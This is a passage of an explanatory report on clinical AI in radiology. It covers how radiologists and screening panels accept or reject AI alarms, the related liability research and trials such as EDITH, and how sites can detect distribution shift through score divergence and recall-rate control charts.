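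Telling reviewers to trust the AI more would lead them to dismiss fewer correct alarms but accept more false ones. Reviewers need to know what the AI reacted to. A box around an area shows where the AI found something but not how strong the evidence is, and Google's system gave the readers in Warren's study boxes without scores. Fifteen of the 21 readers surveyed said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five possible answers.

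Reviewers would also need to weigh the AI's flags differently for different cancers. The AI flagged about 28% of later cancers, only four times the rate in healthy women. A reader who learned to trust the AI from obvious cancers would trust its flags on subtle ones too much. Warren and colleagues suggest showing readers a confidence value for each box and telling them afterwards which alarms turned out to be cancer.

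Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI alone than to have the AI assist the radiologist. ScreenTrustCAD doesn't fit that conclusion well, because its panels found 19 extra cancers by reviewing the AI's flags while rejecting more than 95% of the flags. Recalling all 1,886 women automatically would have more than doubled the trial's recalls.

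### Legal risk

A radiologist who dismisses an alarm also leaves a record of the dismissal. If the patient turns out to have the disease, a lawyer can point out that the AI flagged it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment on how jurors might react. More than 1,300 people read about a radiologist being sued over a missed abnormality, such as bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and they were more likely to blame the radiologist if an AI had detected it.

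*AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, an article by AZmed, which sells radiology AI, reports that 72.9% judged against the radiologist in that situation. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, said that missing something the AI had found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants judged the radiologist less harshly when they learned the AI's error rates. Those rates would be a strong defence in screening. A radiologist accused of dismissing an AI-only flag in ScreenTrustCAD could show that 99 out of 100 such flags did not lead to a cancer diagnosis.

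The way a radiologist works also matters to jurors. In a follow-up experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, with the AI's output. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had first read the scan without the AI and then again with its output. The radiologist's conclusion and the harm to the patient were the same in both versions.

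Reading an image before seeing the AI's result therefore has a legal benefit as well as clinical ones, although a second look takes time and will not always improve the decision. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* also reports that, in earlier research, jurors were less likely to find a radiologist liable when the radiologist had agreed with the AI. If radiologists come to believe this, the safest course for them personally is to follow the AI whether it flags an image or calls it normal. They would recall more healthy women, because few patients sue over an unnecessary test, and would feel safer accepting a wrong normal result.

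The screening studies show little sign of this, since panels rejected most of the AI's alarms. The mock jurors also judged short written cases, whereas a real jury hears expert witnesses and discusses the evidence. In England, a judge normally decides such claims without a jury. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how the public sees these disputes than of how courts will resolve them.

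### The UK trial

EDITH, the large UK trial of AI in breast screening, will show how panels treat these alarms when patients depend on the decision. According to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), researchers plan to divide 660,000 women at about 30 centres equally among three groups. Only about a third of the nearly 700,000 women mentioned in news reports will therefore have AI as the second reader.

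In the first group, two people read each mammogram as usual. In the second, the AI replaces the second reader. In the third, the AI reads first, and its score determines whether one person or two read the examination. Disagreements about recall go to arbitration in every group. In the third group, examinations with a very high AI score also go to arbitration, even if the human readers see nothing wrong. Each centre uses one AI product, chosen at random, and the trial assigns whole clinic days, not individual women, to a group.

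The trial has two main measures. For every 1,000 women screened, the researchers will look for at least one extra cancer and accept no more than two extra recalls. They based the cancer figure on the results of MASAI.

Warren's results suggest that AI as the second reader may not meet the first target. Before arbitration, the AI arm had identified about 1.5 more cancers per 1,000 women than the human arm, but after arbitration the difference was only 0.2. If panels in EDITH reject true alarms as often as Warren's readers did, the trial could show no worthwhile gain even if the AI detects more cancers. The third group may do better because its human readers know the AI's assessment when they read, as they did in MASAI.

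EDITH's readers will have more preparation than Warren's. The University of Warwick's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026) describes a short period at each centre during which two people read as usual but can also consider the AI's result, partly to get used to it. Over the following months, readers will also learn which of the women they recalled had cancer, and from this they could learn to trust the AI's better alarms. However, they won't find out that they wrongly dismissed an alarm until the cancer appears.

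The trial is large enough for researchers to study those dismissals in detail. Warren's panels dismissed the AI's alarms for 80 women who later had an interval or next-round cancer. At the same rate, there would be 350 to 400 such women among the 220,000 with AI as the second reader. Researchers could compare their images with those of healthy women whose alarms were also dismissed, and look for signs that should have led to a recall. They will also record how panels' behaviour varies with the AI product, the length of a reading session and the reader's experience.

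The trial does not vary how the AI presents its alarms, so it can't show whether scores, explanations or fewer false marks would help panels judge them better. If a cancer later appears at the site of a dismissed mark, that will not prove that a recall would have found it. The main analysis will come before researchers can count interval cancers. If enrolment ends in November 2028 as planned, three years of follow-up will run until late 2031.

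## Whether radiologists catch AI errors in hospital practice

Hospital radiologists correct most of the AI errors that researchers have counted, but the usual counting methods miss errors that both the radiologist and the AI make. The best counts come from CT scans for brain haemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull) and pulmonary embolism.

Disease is far more common in these scans than in screening. About one in ten patients scanned for a suspected embolism has one, compared with roughly six in 1,000 women in a breast-screening round. The radiologist also knows why the patient came to hospital, and may have little time because treatment is urgent. The AI usually only moves a scan up the queue or marks a suspicious area, and a radiologist reports every scan.

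### Brain haemorrhage on CT

The most detailed count comes from Moscow, where three commercial AI services processed 439,542 brain scans at 67 hospitals between April 2022 and December 2024. For *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (2025), Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues had two experts re-examine a random sample of 3,409 of the scans. The radiologists who had reported the scans could see the AI's results but didn't have to use them.

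| | AI flagged the scan | AI did not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhage, reported by radiologist | 1,044 | 45 |
| Haemorrhage, missed by radiologist | 12 | 0 |
| No haemorrhage, but radiologist reported one | 0 | 4 |
| No haemorrhage, and radiologist reported none | 293 | 2,011 |

The AI missed 45 haemorrhages and raised 293 false alarms. Radiologists reported all the missed haemorrhages and rejected all the false alarms. They made 16 errors of their own, missing 12 haemorrhages and reporting four that experts did not find.

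Radiologists did much better here than in the laboratory experiments on automation bias, where readers missed many of the cancers that the AI missed. Fresh blood usually looks bright on CT, and many of these patients had a head injury or sudden symptoms, so radiologists had good reason to look for bleeding.

The AI had flagged all 12 haemorrhages that the radiologists missed, so a falsely reassuring result can't explain any of them. Khoruzhaya and colleagues write that the radiologists did not use the AI's results "for unknown reasons". The radiologists may never have opened the AI's output, or they may have looked at it and disagreed. About 22% of the AI's alarms were false, so radiologists may also have learned to discount them. The study had no group of radiologists working without AI, so it can't show whether the AI caused any of the 12 misses, or how many of the other 1,089 haemorrhages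 radiologists would have missed without it.

Not all 12 cases were overlooked emergencies. Most of the bleeds were small, two were old, and several patients had recently had brain surgery, which leaves blood and scarring that are hard to interpret. In one man whose haemorrhage had already been drained, the radiologist described the remaining blood inaccurately, probably in haste.

The zero in the table may understate how often the radiologists and the AI missed the same bleed. If their errors were unrelated, a sample this size would contain about half a shared miss on average (12 × 45 ÷ 1,101), so finding none is unremarkable. But both had trouble with small bleeds and with subarachnoid haemorrhage, a thin layer of blood over the brain's surface, so some overlap is likely. The experts could also see the radiologist's report and the AI's result, which gave them less reason to search a scan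 closely when both called it normal. Some shared misses may therefore be among the 2,011 scans in the last row.

Khoruzhaya and colleagues cite another study that did compare radiologists with and without AI on brain scans. Accuracy was above 99% both ways and did not differ significantly. When radiologists are already this accurate, a tool can't improve their results much, though it could still help them catch the few bleeds they would otherwise miss.

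### Measuring AI against the radiologist's report

Most studies of deployed tools treat the radiologist's final report as the correct answer, because hospitals already have one for every scan. This hides any error that the radiologist and the AI share. If both miss a haemorrhage, the study counts the scan as a correct negative for both.

Suppose 100 patients have a haemorrhage and the AI misses 15. In one hospital, radiologists notice most of these, and only five go unreported. In another, where radiologists trust the AI more, ten go unreported. In both hospitals, radiologists also miss three haemorrhages that the AI flagged.

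| | Radiologists who trust the AI less | Radiologists who trust the AI more |
|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhages missed by both | 5 | 10 |
| Radiologists' true sensitivity | 92% | 87% |
| Radiologists' sensitivity if experts re-read only disagreements | 97% | 97% |
| AI's true sensitivity | 85% | 85% |
| AI's sensitivity measured against the final report | 89% | 94% |

The second hospital gives worse care, but its AI appears to perform better. When a radiologist accepts the AI's wrong reading and misses a haemorrhage, the haemorrhage isn't recorded as a known case, so the AI's miss isn't counted. Having experts re-read the scans on which the radiologist and the AI disagree doesn't solve this, because the two agreed on these scans. The radiologists in the two hospitals get the same score, even though those in the second miss five more haemorrhages.

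Studies have this problem to different degrees. *Clinical Impact of an AI Decision Support System* compared the AI's haemorrhage alarms with specialists' final reports but did not re-examine the 2,018 scans that the AI had called negative, so it can show how many alarms the reports confirmed but not how many haemorrhages the AI missed. *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment* acknowledges that radiologists could consult the AI while writing the reports used for comparison.

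When AI software runs silently, radiologists don't see its output, so it can't influence their reports. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* used this method on 23,251 emergency chest X-rays. The AI detected 74.5% of the rib fractures in radiologists' reports, but the reports confirmed only 24.2% of its alarms. Radiologists often miss rib fractures on chest X-rays, so some of the unconfirmed alarms may have been correct. A silent test also can't show how radiologists respond to alarms.

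Blinded re-reading is better if the experts see neither the report nor the AI's output, and if they also read a sample of scans that both the radiologist and the AI called normal. It is expensive because most of those scans really are normal. Experts can also miss what the original radiologist missed, especially on X-rays, where a CT scan or a later image may be the only way to tell.

Incident reports cover errors that staff or patients noticed and thought worth recording. They can show how an error happened, such as a radiologist closing an alert meant for another scan, but they can't provide an error rate because nobody knows how many incidents went unreported. An error that the radiologist and the AI both make is especially unlikely to be reported that day.

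Patient follow-up can reveal errors that the AI and the radiologist both made if the disease later becomes obvious. It works less well when a small bleed or clot resolves on its own, or when a new one forms after the scan.

### When radiologists and AI disagree about pulmonary embolism

At Northwell Health, a hospital network in New York, experts reviewed every disagreement between radiologists and an AI made by Aidoc. AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* describes the procedure. In a required field of each report, radiologists record whether they found an embolism, and software compares their answer with the AI's result. If the two differ, an expert decides whether the radiologist or the AI was right. The process counts errors, and the hospital also corrects the patient's report if necessary.

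*AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reports the results of a review of 32,501 scans. Radiologists and the AI agreed on 97.8% of them. Where they disagreed, experts sided with the radiologist 88.7% of the time.

| | Experts agreed with the radiologist |
|---|---|
| AI flagged an embolism, radiologist did not report one | 85.6% |
| Radiologist reported an embolism, AI did not flag one | 89.8% |

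The published percentages imply that radiologists rejected somewhat under 200 alarms, roughly 25 of which had flagged real embolisms. Most rejections were therefore correct, but about one in seven left an embolism out of the report until experts reviewed it. The radiologists also reported more than 500 embolisms that the AI had not flagged, and the experts confirmed about nine in ten of them.

Northwell's figure of 99.2% for the radiologists' sensitivity is less secure. It seems to count as misses only those 25 or so embolisms that the AI had flagged, leaving out any that both missed. The radiologists had also seen the AI's results. When the team first presented the data in 2024, AuntMinnie reported that the AI had been right in 23% of disagreements, about twice the published figure of 11.3%, so the result seems to depend on how the team settled the disputed scans.

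A longer study shows that radiologists' willingness to reject alarms can change a great deal. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists at an academic health system that introduced embolism software between 2019 and 2022. The radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's alarms in the first year after it was introduced and about 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off.

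The fall could mean that radiologists learned that most alarms were right. They could also have become less critical, or more worried about being sued if they rejected a correct alarm. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't distinguish these explanations because they had no independent diagnosis for each scan. The share of scans on which radiologists diagnosed an embolism barely changed (10.1% before AI and 10.3% after), so there is no sign that they began accepting many false alarms. Small changes in opposite directions could still have cancelled out.

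Averages also hide large differences between radiologists. Even after five years, some rejected about half the alarms while others accepted nearly all of them. The software recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the AI's key image. Those who did this for about a quarter of alarms had the highest acceptance rate, 91%. Those who did it least and those who did it most each accepted about 81%. The team suggests that the radiologists who did it least ignored the AI, while those who did it most checked it closely. If so, a hospital that monitors only rejection rates could not distinguish these two very different kinds of review.

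Repeat scans provide a little evidence on whether the radiologist or the AI was right. The published percentages correspond to 26 patients who had another scan within 30 days after a radiologist rejected an alarm. On the second scan, the radiologist and the AI agreed that 17 of these patients had no embolism and that eight did. Radiologists probably missed some of those eight embolisms the first time, but others could have formed after the first scan. Doctors order repeat scans mainly for patients they are still worried about, so embolisms are probably less common among all patients whose alarms were rejected.

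### When the AI gives no alarm

In the academic health system, about 15% of the embolisms that radiologists diagnosed were on scans the AI had called negative. The share at Northwell was similar. Radiologists evidently still search scans that the AI calls negative, although neither study can show how many embolisms both they and the AI missed.

Radiologists are more likely to overlook an embolism when nobody suspects one. *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* (O'Herlihy, Gorman and colleagues, 2026) studied scans that a Dublin hospital had performed for other reasons, such as cancer staging. It compared a four-month period before the hospital introduced Aidoc's software with the same months a year later. Radiologists reported embolisms on 0.35% of scans before and 0.63% after.

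In the later period, radiologists reported 35 incidental embolisms. The AI had flagged 21 of them, marked 11 as negative and not analysed the scans for the other three, so radiologists found 40% without an alarm. O'Herlihy and colleagues suggest that having the software may have made radiologists examine the lung arteries more carefully, which would be the opposite of automation bias. Without a comparison group from the same period, they can't separate this effect from other changes at the hospital.

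The software failed to analyse 21.3% of the eligible scans. Most of these were heart or neck scans that the hospital's system did not send to the right model, a fault that staff corrected near the end of the study. To a radiologist, a scan that the AI has not analysed can look the same as one it has marked negative, since neither produces an alarm. A display that distinguished the two would at least keep radiologists from mistaking an unanalysed scan for a negative one.

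The AI's sensitivity of 65.6% on the scans it analysed may be an overestimate, because the study used the original reports as its standard and so didn't count embolisms that both the radiologist and the AI missed. O'Herlihy and colleagues cite research on patients with cancer in which 72% of the incidental embolisms found by a retrospective search with AI had initially gone unreported. Most shrank or disappeared without treatment, but in almost a quarter of the patients an embolism grew or a new one developed. Some of the embolisms missed by both therefore matter a good deal, while finding others might only expose a patient to unnecessary blood thinners.

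### Chest X-rays and fractures

Disagreements are much more common when the software checks for many kinds of abnormality. LungIMPACT, a randomised trial described in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, used AI to decide which chest X-rays to report first. The AI's findings differed from those of the radiologist or reporting radiographer on about 30% of the X-rays, and experts reviewed 26,505 (94%) of these disagreements.

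False alarms were far more common than misses. Staff said they could dismiss most false alarms quickly. More than half of the findings the AI missed were enlarged hearts or fell into a category unrelated to lung cancer.

Some patients whose readers had dismissed a positive AI finding were later diagnosed with lung cancer, and their diagnoses seemed to take longer. The researchers knew of only a few definite reader errors among these cases. In the others, the image may not have justified a CT scan, even with the AI's flag. Arbitration panels in breast screening face a similar problem, and the trial team suggests a similar remedy, which is to combine the AI's finding with the patient's underlying risk of cancer.

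Disagreement can also be common because the AI and the radiologist describe the same thing differently. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* compared a nodule detector with radiologists' reports on 650 scans. The two had to match on the presence, number, size and location of nodules, and they differed on 546 scans (84%). A chest radiologist reviewed the differences and agreed with the original report on all but two. If the reviewer was right, checking these differences would lead to almost no corrections. But one person's judgement is a weak standard for small nodules, and a reviewer who can see the report may be inclined to accept it.

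There is less evidence on overrides for fractures. The protocol for the SAMURAI-fracture trial, *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence*, cites estimates that emergency staff in England miss a fracture on between 3.7% and 8.7% of X-rays. A junior doctor or nurse practitioner often reads the X-ray first, and may have less basis than a radiologist for overruling the AI.

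AI could help most with fractures that are hard to see. *Artificial intelligence-based diagnosis of non-displaced femoral neck fractures* examined hip fractures in which the bone had cracked but not moved. Radiologists had missed 15 of 197 and classed another 22 as doubtful, while the AI missed two and classed six as doubtful. The benefit depends on whether staff believe the AI when they can't see the crack themselves.

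A hospital can measure the benefit by counting how often it has to call patients back after someone corrects the first reading. Deffaa, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection*, used this measure for children who came to a German hospital outside normal working hours. It counts errors that mattered enough to bring a child back, but leaves out fractures that the later reader also missed or that healed unnoticed.

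### Brain aneurysms

An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery that can burst and bleed. Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) reports on 3,856 scans of the head's blood vessels at Northwell. Radiologists read the scans without seeing the AI's results, so the AI could not have influenced their reports. This avoids one of the problems in Northwell's embolism study.

| | Radiologists | AI |
|---|---|---|
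| Sensitivity | 71.8% | 84.6% |
| Share of positive results that were correct | 92.7% | 78.2% |

The AI found aneurysms on 55 scans where radiologists had reported none. According to the published figures, radiologists had found about 141 cases, and the study added the AI's 55 to get the total of 196 it used to calculate sensitivity. That total excludes any aneurysm that both the radiologists and the AI missed, so the true sensitivity of each could be lower.

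The same figures imply that the AI alone flagged about 100 scans and that slightly more than half of those flags were correct. In Northwell's embolism study, only about one in seven rejected alarms was correct. The difference is partly because radiologists in the embolism study had already seen the alarms and accepted those that convinced them, whereas in the aneurysm study nobody had acted on the AI's results. Radiologists may also overlook aneurysms more often because they are looking for something else, such as a blocked artery.

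The study also can't show that radiologists would have reported the extra 55 if they had seen the alarms. *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* (Di Noto, Jankowski and colleagues, 2025) compared radiologists' detection of aneurysms on MRI with and without AI. Their sensitivity did not improve significantly with AI, and both junior and senior radiologists took longer. That experiment used a different type of scan and different software, so the two results don't contradict each other. But Northwell's calculated 39% increase in detection assumes that radiologists would accept every correct alarm.

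### The cost of checking alarms

Radiologists have to check an AI alert before they can reject it, which takes time. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist and former president of the Radiological Society of North America, said in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage tools can "slow radiology down" because someone has to work out which detections are true.

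*Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* describes a study that timed radiologists reading scans for brain haemorrhage with AI. They took a median of 1 minute 14 seconds longer on scans with a false alarm, and 1 minute 5 seconds longer on scans where the AI had missed a haemorrhage. The AI may not have caused all of the delay, because false alarms often come from surgery, tumours or image artefacts, which would make a scan slow to read anyway.

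If each of the 293 false alarms in the Moscow sample had taken 74 seconds to deal with, radiologists would have lost about six hours over 3,409 scans, or six seconds per scan. The average loss is small, but it comes as interruptions, sometimes while another patient's scan is waiting. The burden also depends on the product. In Moscow, one service wrongly flagged about a quarter of scans without a haemorrhage, while the other two wrongly flagged fewer than a tenth.

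Radiologists can save time when AI calls a film negative, but not necessarily much. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* cites a study in which AI reduced the reading time for chest X-rays by 1.5 seconds per film, and the saving came only from films that the AI called negative. Over four months, 11 radiologists saved a total of 7.8 hours on 18,680 films.

Moving urgent scans up the queue is supposed to make up for false alarms, and one deployment discussed earlier shortened the time to an embolism report by about 12 minutes. But AuntMinnie's *How effective is AI for detecting PE on CTPA studies?* describes a 2023 study in which embolism triage reduced how long scans waited without changing radiologists' accuracy, their miss rate or the overall time to a report. A Yale team found no improvement in reporting time or length of hospital stay, according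 to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, a report from an April 2026 conference.

Triage can't help if the radiologist opens the scan before the alert arrives. For the typical radiologist in Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' study, this happened with 99.7% of alerts. The software was meant to reorder the queue, but in practice it mostly served as a second opinion during the reading.

Khoruzhaya and colleagues propose that radiologists review the AI's alarms in batches, perhaps at the end of a shift. This would prevent interruptions and let radiologists finish an independent reading first. However, a patient with a missed haemorrhage could wait hours for the correction, so hospitals would probably have to limit batching to less urgent findings.

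### Checking reports that AI has drafted

Some newer products draft a report for the radiologist to edit and sign, so the radiologist checks the AI's work on every case, not just the flagged ones. Langlotz says starting from a draft saves time and mental effort. Some drafting tools only summarise what a radiologist has already dictated, so the radiologist has looked at the scan before the AI writes anything. Drafts are harder to review when the tool writes them directly from the images.

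Aidoc's First Read uses AI to draft radiology reports. Imaging Technology News (2026) reported in June that it was for investigational use only and that the US Food and Drug Administration had not cleared it. *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes preliminary results from more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays, which Aidoc released on 30 November. Independent specialist radiologists rated the reports without knowing which ones had started as an AI draft.

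| | With First Read | Without First Read |
|---|---|---|
| CT, reviewers agreed with the report | 97.0% | 94.5% |
| CT, discrepancies likely to matter clinically | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| Chest X-ray, reviewers agreed with the report | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Chest X-ray, discrepancies likely to matter clinically | 3.3% | 4.8% |

These differences are large enough to matter, as they would mean about 20 fewer important discrepancies per 1,000 CT reports and 15 fewer per 1,000 X-ray reports. Blinding the reviewers prevented them from favouring the company's product or marking it down. But the results come from the company that sells the software, and they show an effect of First Read only if the two groups had similar patients and similar radiologists. Reviewers may also have missed some of the same findings as the radiologists whose reports they rated.

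The discrepancy rate doesn't measure how well radiologists check drafts. The 24 important discrepancies in every 1,000 CT reports written with First Read may include both draft errors that the radiologist overlooked and mistakes the radiologist introduced. If most came from the drafts, better review could remove them. To find out, researchers would need to keep each original draft, have experts mark its errors without seeing the signed report, and count how many of those errors the radiologist left in. They could also plant errors in some drafts, as long as someone corrected them before they could affect a patient.

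Omissions are probably the hardest errors to catch. If an AI draft wrongly describes a fracture in the left hip, the radiologist can check the hip, but if it leaves out a small lung nodule, nothing in the text points to the nodule, and the report may still read as fluent and complete. A phrase such as "no other abnormality" is even harder to check because the radiologist has to search the whole scan. Radiologists who read the scan before opening the draft keep an independent view but lose some of the time the draft was meant to save.

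## Noticing when a whole site has moved away from the training data

A detector that checks images one at a time can pick out a single odd scan. A distribution shift, in which a new scanner, a software update or a different group of patients changes most of the images at a site, is harder to notice. Each image still looks ordinary to the reviewer, and the change shows up only in statistics across many images.

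Suppose an AI flagged 6.3% of mammograms before a clinic changed its scanners and flags 10.9% afterwards. A radiologist who reads 50 examinations in a session would see about five flags instead of three, a difference that could easily happen by chance. Over 25,000 examinations, roughly a year's work for some UK screening services, the AI would flag about 1,150 more women than before. If the change had lowered the scores instead, the radiologist would see fewer flags, and few people would complain.

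Looking more closely at the images may not reveal that a site has moved away from the training data. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where a software upgrade sharpened the images so slightly that people could hardly see the difference, but the AI began recalling about four times as many women.

### When the ranking holds but the threshold fails

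A shift can make an AI's decisions less accurate without harming its ability to tell cancers from healthy tissue. Suppose two women with cancer score 60 and 80, the two highest-scoring healthy women score 35 and 45, and the threshold is 50. A new scanner adds 20 points to every score. Both women with cancer still score higher than every healthy woman, so the AUC is unchanged, but the two healthy women now score 55 and 65 and the AI flags them. If the scanner had subtracted 20 points instead, the AI would have missed the cancer that used to score 60. Moving the threshold 20 points in the same direction as the scores fixes either problem.

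Google's breast-screening AI ran at two London services between November 2023 and February 2024, as Kelly, Wilson and colleagues report in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. It assessed 9,266 women's mammograms in the background, without affecting their care. The team had set the AI's thresholds using older images, then checked the recall rates after about two weeks and reset the thresholds.

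| | AI recall rate | First reader's recall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Service 1, original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Service 1, new threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2, original threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Service 2, new threshold | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The AI ranked images as well in the live deployment as in the older data, with an AUC of 0.98 in both, but its thresholds were a problem. The team wanted the AI to recall at most two percentage points more women than the first reader did. After the reset, service 1 just met that target, but service 2 was still more than five points above the first reader. One adjustment based on two weeks of data was evidently not enough at service 2.

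Kelly and colleagues attribute the shift to several changes over the eight years between the two sets of images: newer mammography machines, more specific human readers, and a different mix of women. In the older data, which covered five services, the AI recalled 10.9% of the 4,692 women imaged on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of the 77,840 imaged on its predecessor. These were different groups of women, so the machine may not explain the whole gap. The upgrade that Mackenzie and colleagues describe is clearer evidence that equipment alone can cause such a jump.

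Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, tested many kinds of mismatch on past Swedish mammograms. They set the thresholds of three AI systems using one group of images, applied them to another, and compared the results with those from properly chosen thresholds. The ranges below cover the three systems.

| Threshold set on | Applied to | Cancers found | False positives |
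|---|---|---|---|
| Philips images | GE images | 13–33% fewer | 39–78% fewer |
| GE images | Philips images | 11–33% more | 63–442% more |
| Women aged 40–49 | All ages | 19–36% more | 130–232% more |
| Women aged 70–74 | All ages | 2–9% fewer | 11–26% fewer |
| All but the densest breasts | All women | 6–7% more | 27–35% more |

The first row is the most worrying because the AI would seem to have improved, with fewer healthy women recalled and less work for reviewers, while it missed up to a third of the cancers it should have found. In the last row, leaving out the densest breasts did not significantly change the AUC but moved the threshold enough to produce about 30% more false positives.

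Changing the threshold can't correct for every shift. *The silent trial* describes a model for assessing obstructed kidneys in young children. Its performance dropped sharply when researchers tested it on new patients without using the results in their care. The new patients were younger (35 weeks old on average, compared with 61), more of them had the obstruction on the right side, and their images looked different even after the same preparation. Adding age and side to the model improved its AUC only slightly. Kelly and colleagues expect that changing the threshold will handle moderate drift in mammography, but that large changes in how machines take images may require retraining.

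### How often sites change

Mammography equipment varies widely even within one country. Mackenzie and colleagues collected settings from 498 UK machines between January 2023 and February 2024. They found seven models, each with two to seven versions of its workstation software in use. Siemens machines used 80% to 150% of the standard X-ray dose, and one centre appeared to have custom image processing.

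The team also followed 26 Hologic machines that one physics department tested between 2011 and 2024. At any time, two to six software versions were in use across them. One version stayed in use for ten years, while others lasted only one or two. The audit recorded settings and did not run any AI, so it can't show how many of these differences matter. But an AI company can't test every combination, and some will change after a hospital has bought the product. Manufacturers' update notes are not always complete, and a hospital sometimes can't reverse an update that harms the AI's results.

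In GEMINI, the Scottish study, de Vries and colleagues paused all hardware and software changes to the mammography machines to avoid this problem. The AI still recalled 14.6% of women, up from 13.0% in earlier data from the same site. The increase could be natural variation or the result of a software change before the study began. The vendor had recommended recalibrating the AI first, but time and governance constraints prevented this. A permanent service can't pause equipment changes for years, and it may face the same constraints whenever it needs a new threshold.

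Updating the AI can also shift its scores. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran two versions of Transpara on 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The newer version was better overall. It gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found by screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version. The two versions gave that score to nearly the same share of all examinations (10.7% and 10.1%).

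These averages hide changes in both directions. Of the cancers found at screening, 58 rose to a score of 10 and 11 fell below it. Of the 200 interval cancers, 23 rose and 24 fell. If a programme used a score of 10 to decide which women get two readers, as MASAI did, the update would give more women with cancer a second reader, but some other women with cancer would lose theirs. A chart of how many examinations scored 10 would barely change after the update, so the programme would need to rerun old cases with known outcomes before installing it.

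### What a site can monitor

The earliest warning comes from the header of each digital image, which records the scanner model, software version, dose and processing settings. A program can read the header and report a change with the first image after an update. But Mackenzie and colleagues found that manufacturers store the processing settings in different places, often as strings of letters and numbers without a key, which makes the headers harder to read. Software can also track properties of the images themselves, such as average brightness or sharpness.

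A site can also repeatedly image a phantom, or artificial breast, and run the AI on the results. The phantom doesn't change, so any change in the score must come from the equipment or software. De Vries and colleagues suggest using realistic breast phantoms for this. However, the phantom that UK services commonly use does not closely resemble a breast, and image processing may affect it differently from real tissue.

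The next thing to watch is the distribution of the AI's scores. Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues (2026), in *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology*, recommend comparing recent scores with those from when the AI went into use. One measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the original distribution, Q is this week's and M is the average of the two, then

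JSD = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

where H is entropy, as in the earlier section on uncertainty. The result is 0 bits if the distributions are identical and 1 bit if they don't overlap at all.

Suppose 60% of examinations originally had low scores, 30% medium and 10% high, and this week the shares are 45%, 35% and 20%. The average of the two distributions has an entropy of 1.43 bits, and the distributions themselves have 1.30 and 1.51, so the divergence is about 0.02 bits. With 500 examinations a week, chance alone would seldom produce more than 0.003 bits. The divergence doesn't show the cause or direction of the change. A screening van that moved to a town with older residents could produce the same figure as a faulty update.

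In an example from Venugopal and colleagues, a scanner had a software update in week 6, and the weekly divergence crossed its limit in week 7. Staff looked for the cause and paused the AI in week 8 while they fixed how the system prepared images. They then retested and restarted the AI, and the divergence was back to normal by week 10. Monitoring caught the change, but the AI kept triaging scans for a week or two after the update. At a screening site with 500 examinations a week and an AI that cleared 56.7% of them (the share tagged normal in PRAIM), a two-week delay would leave about 570 women with images nobody had read. The site would need a rule for finding and reading those examinations.

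### Setting limits on recall rates

Recall rates are easier to interpret than divergence, and a control chart can show when one has moved more than chance would explain. The chart plots the rate each week against limits that are usually three standard deviations from the normal level:

p ± 3√[p(1 − p)/n]

With a normal AI recall rate of 6.3% and 500 examinations a week, the chart's limits are 3.0% and 9.6%. If every scanner changed and the rate rose to 10.9%, the chart would usually raise an alarm in the first week.

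If the site replaces only one of its four scanners, the overall rate rises to about 7.5%, well within the limits. A separate chart for the new scanner would have only 125 examinations a week and an upper limit of 12.8%, so the scanner's rate of 10.9% would not trigger it either. Staff would have to combine about four weeks of images from that scanner before the change was detectable.

Narrower limits would detect changes sooner but cause more false alarms. With limits at three standard deviations, chance alone puts about one point in 370 outside them. A programme that charted five signals every week at 12 sites would plot 3,120 points a year and could expect about eight false alarms. The real number would probably be higher, because the formula assumes the mix of women stays the same. Kelly and colleagues saw large week-to-week swings in both the AI's results and the readers', and warn that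 the swings make drift hard to detect.

Plotting the human readers' recall rate beside the AI's can help explain a change. If both rise, the women being screened may have changed, whereas a rise in the AI's rate alone suggests a change in the software or the images. The comparison works only while people read a comparable set of examinations without seeing the AI's output. A normal recall rate doesn't prove that the AI is working, since it could flag the usual number of women but the wrong ones.

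### Why cancer outcomes come too late

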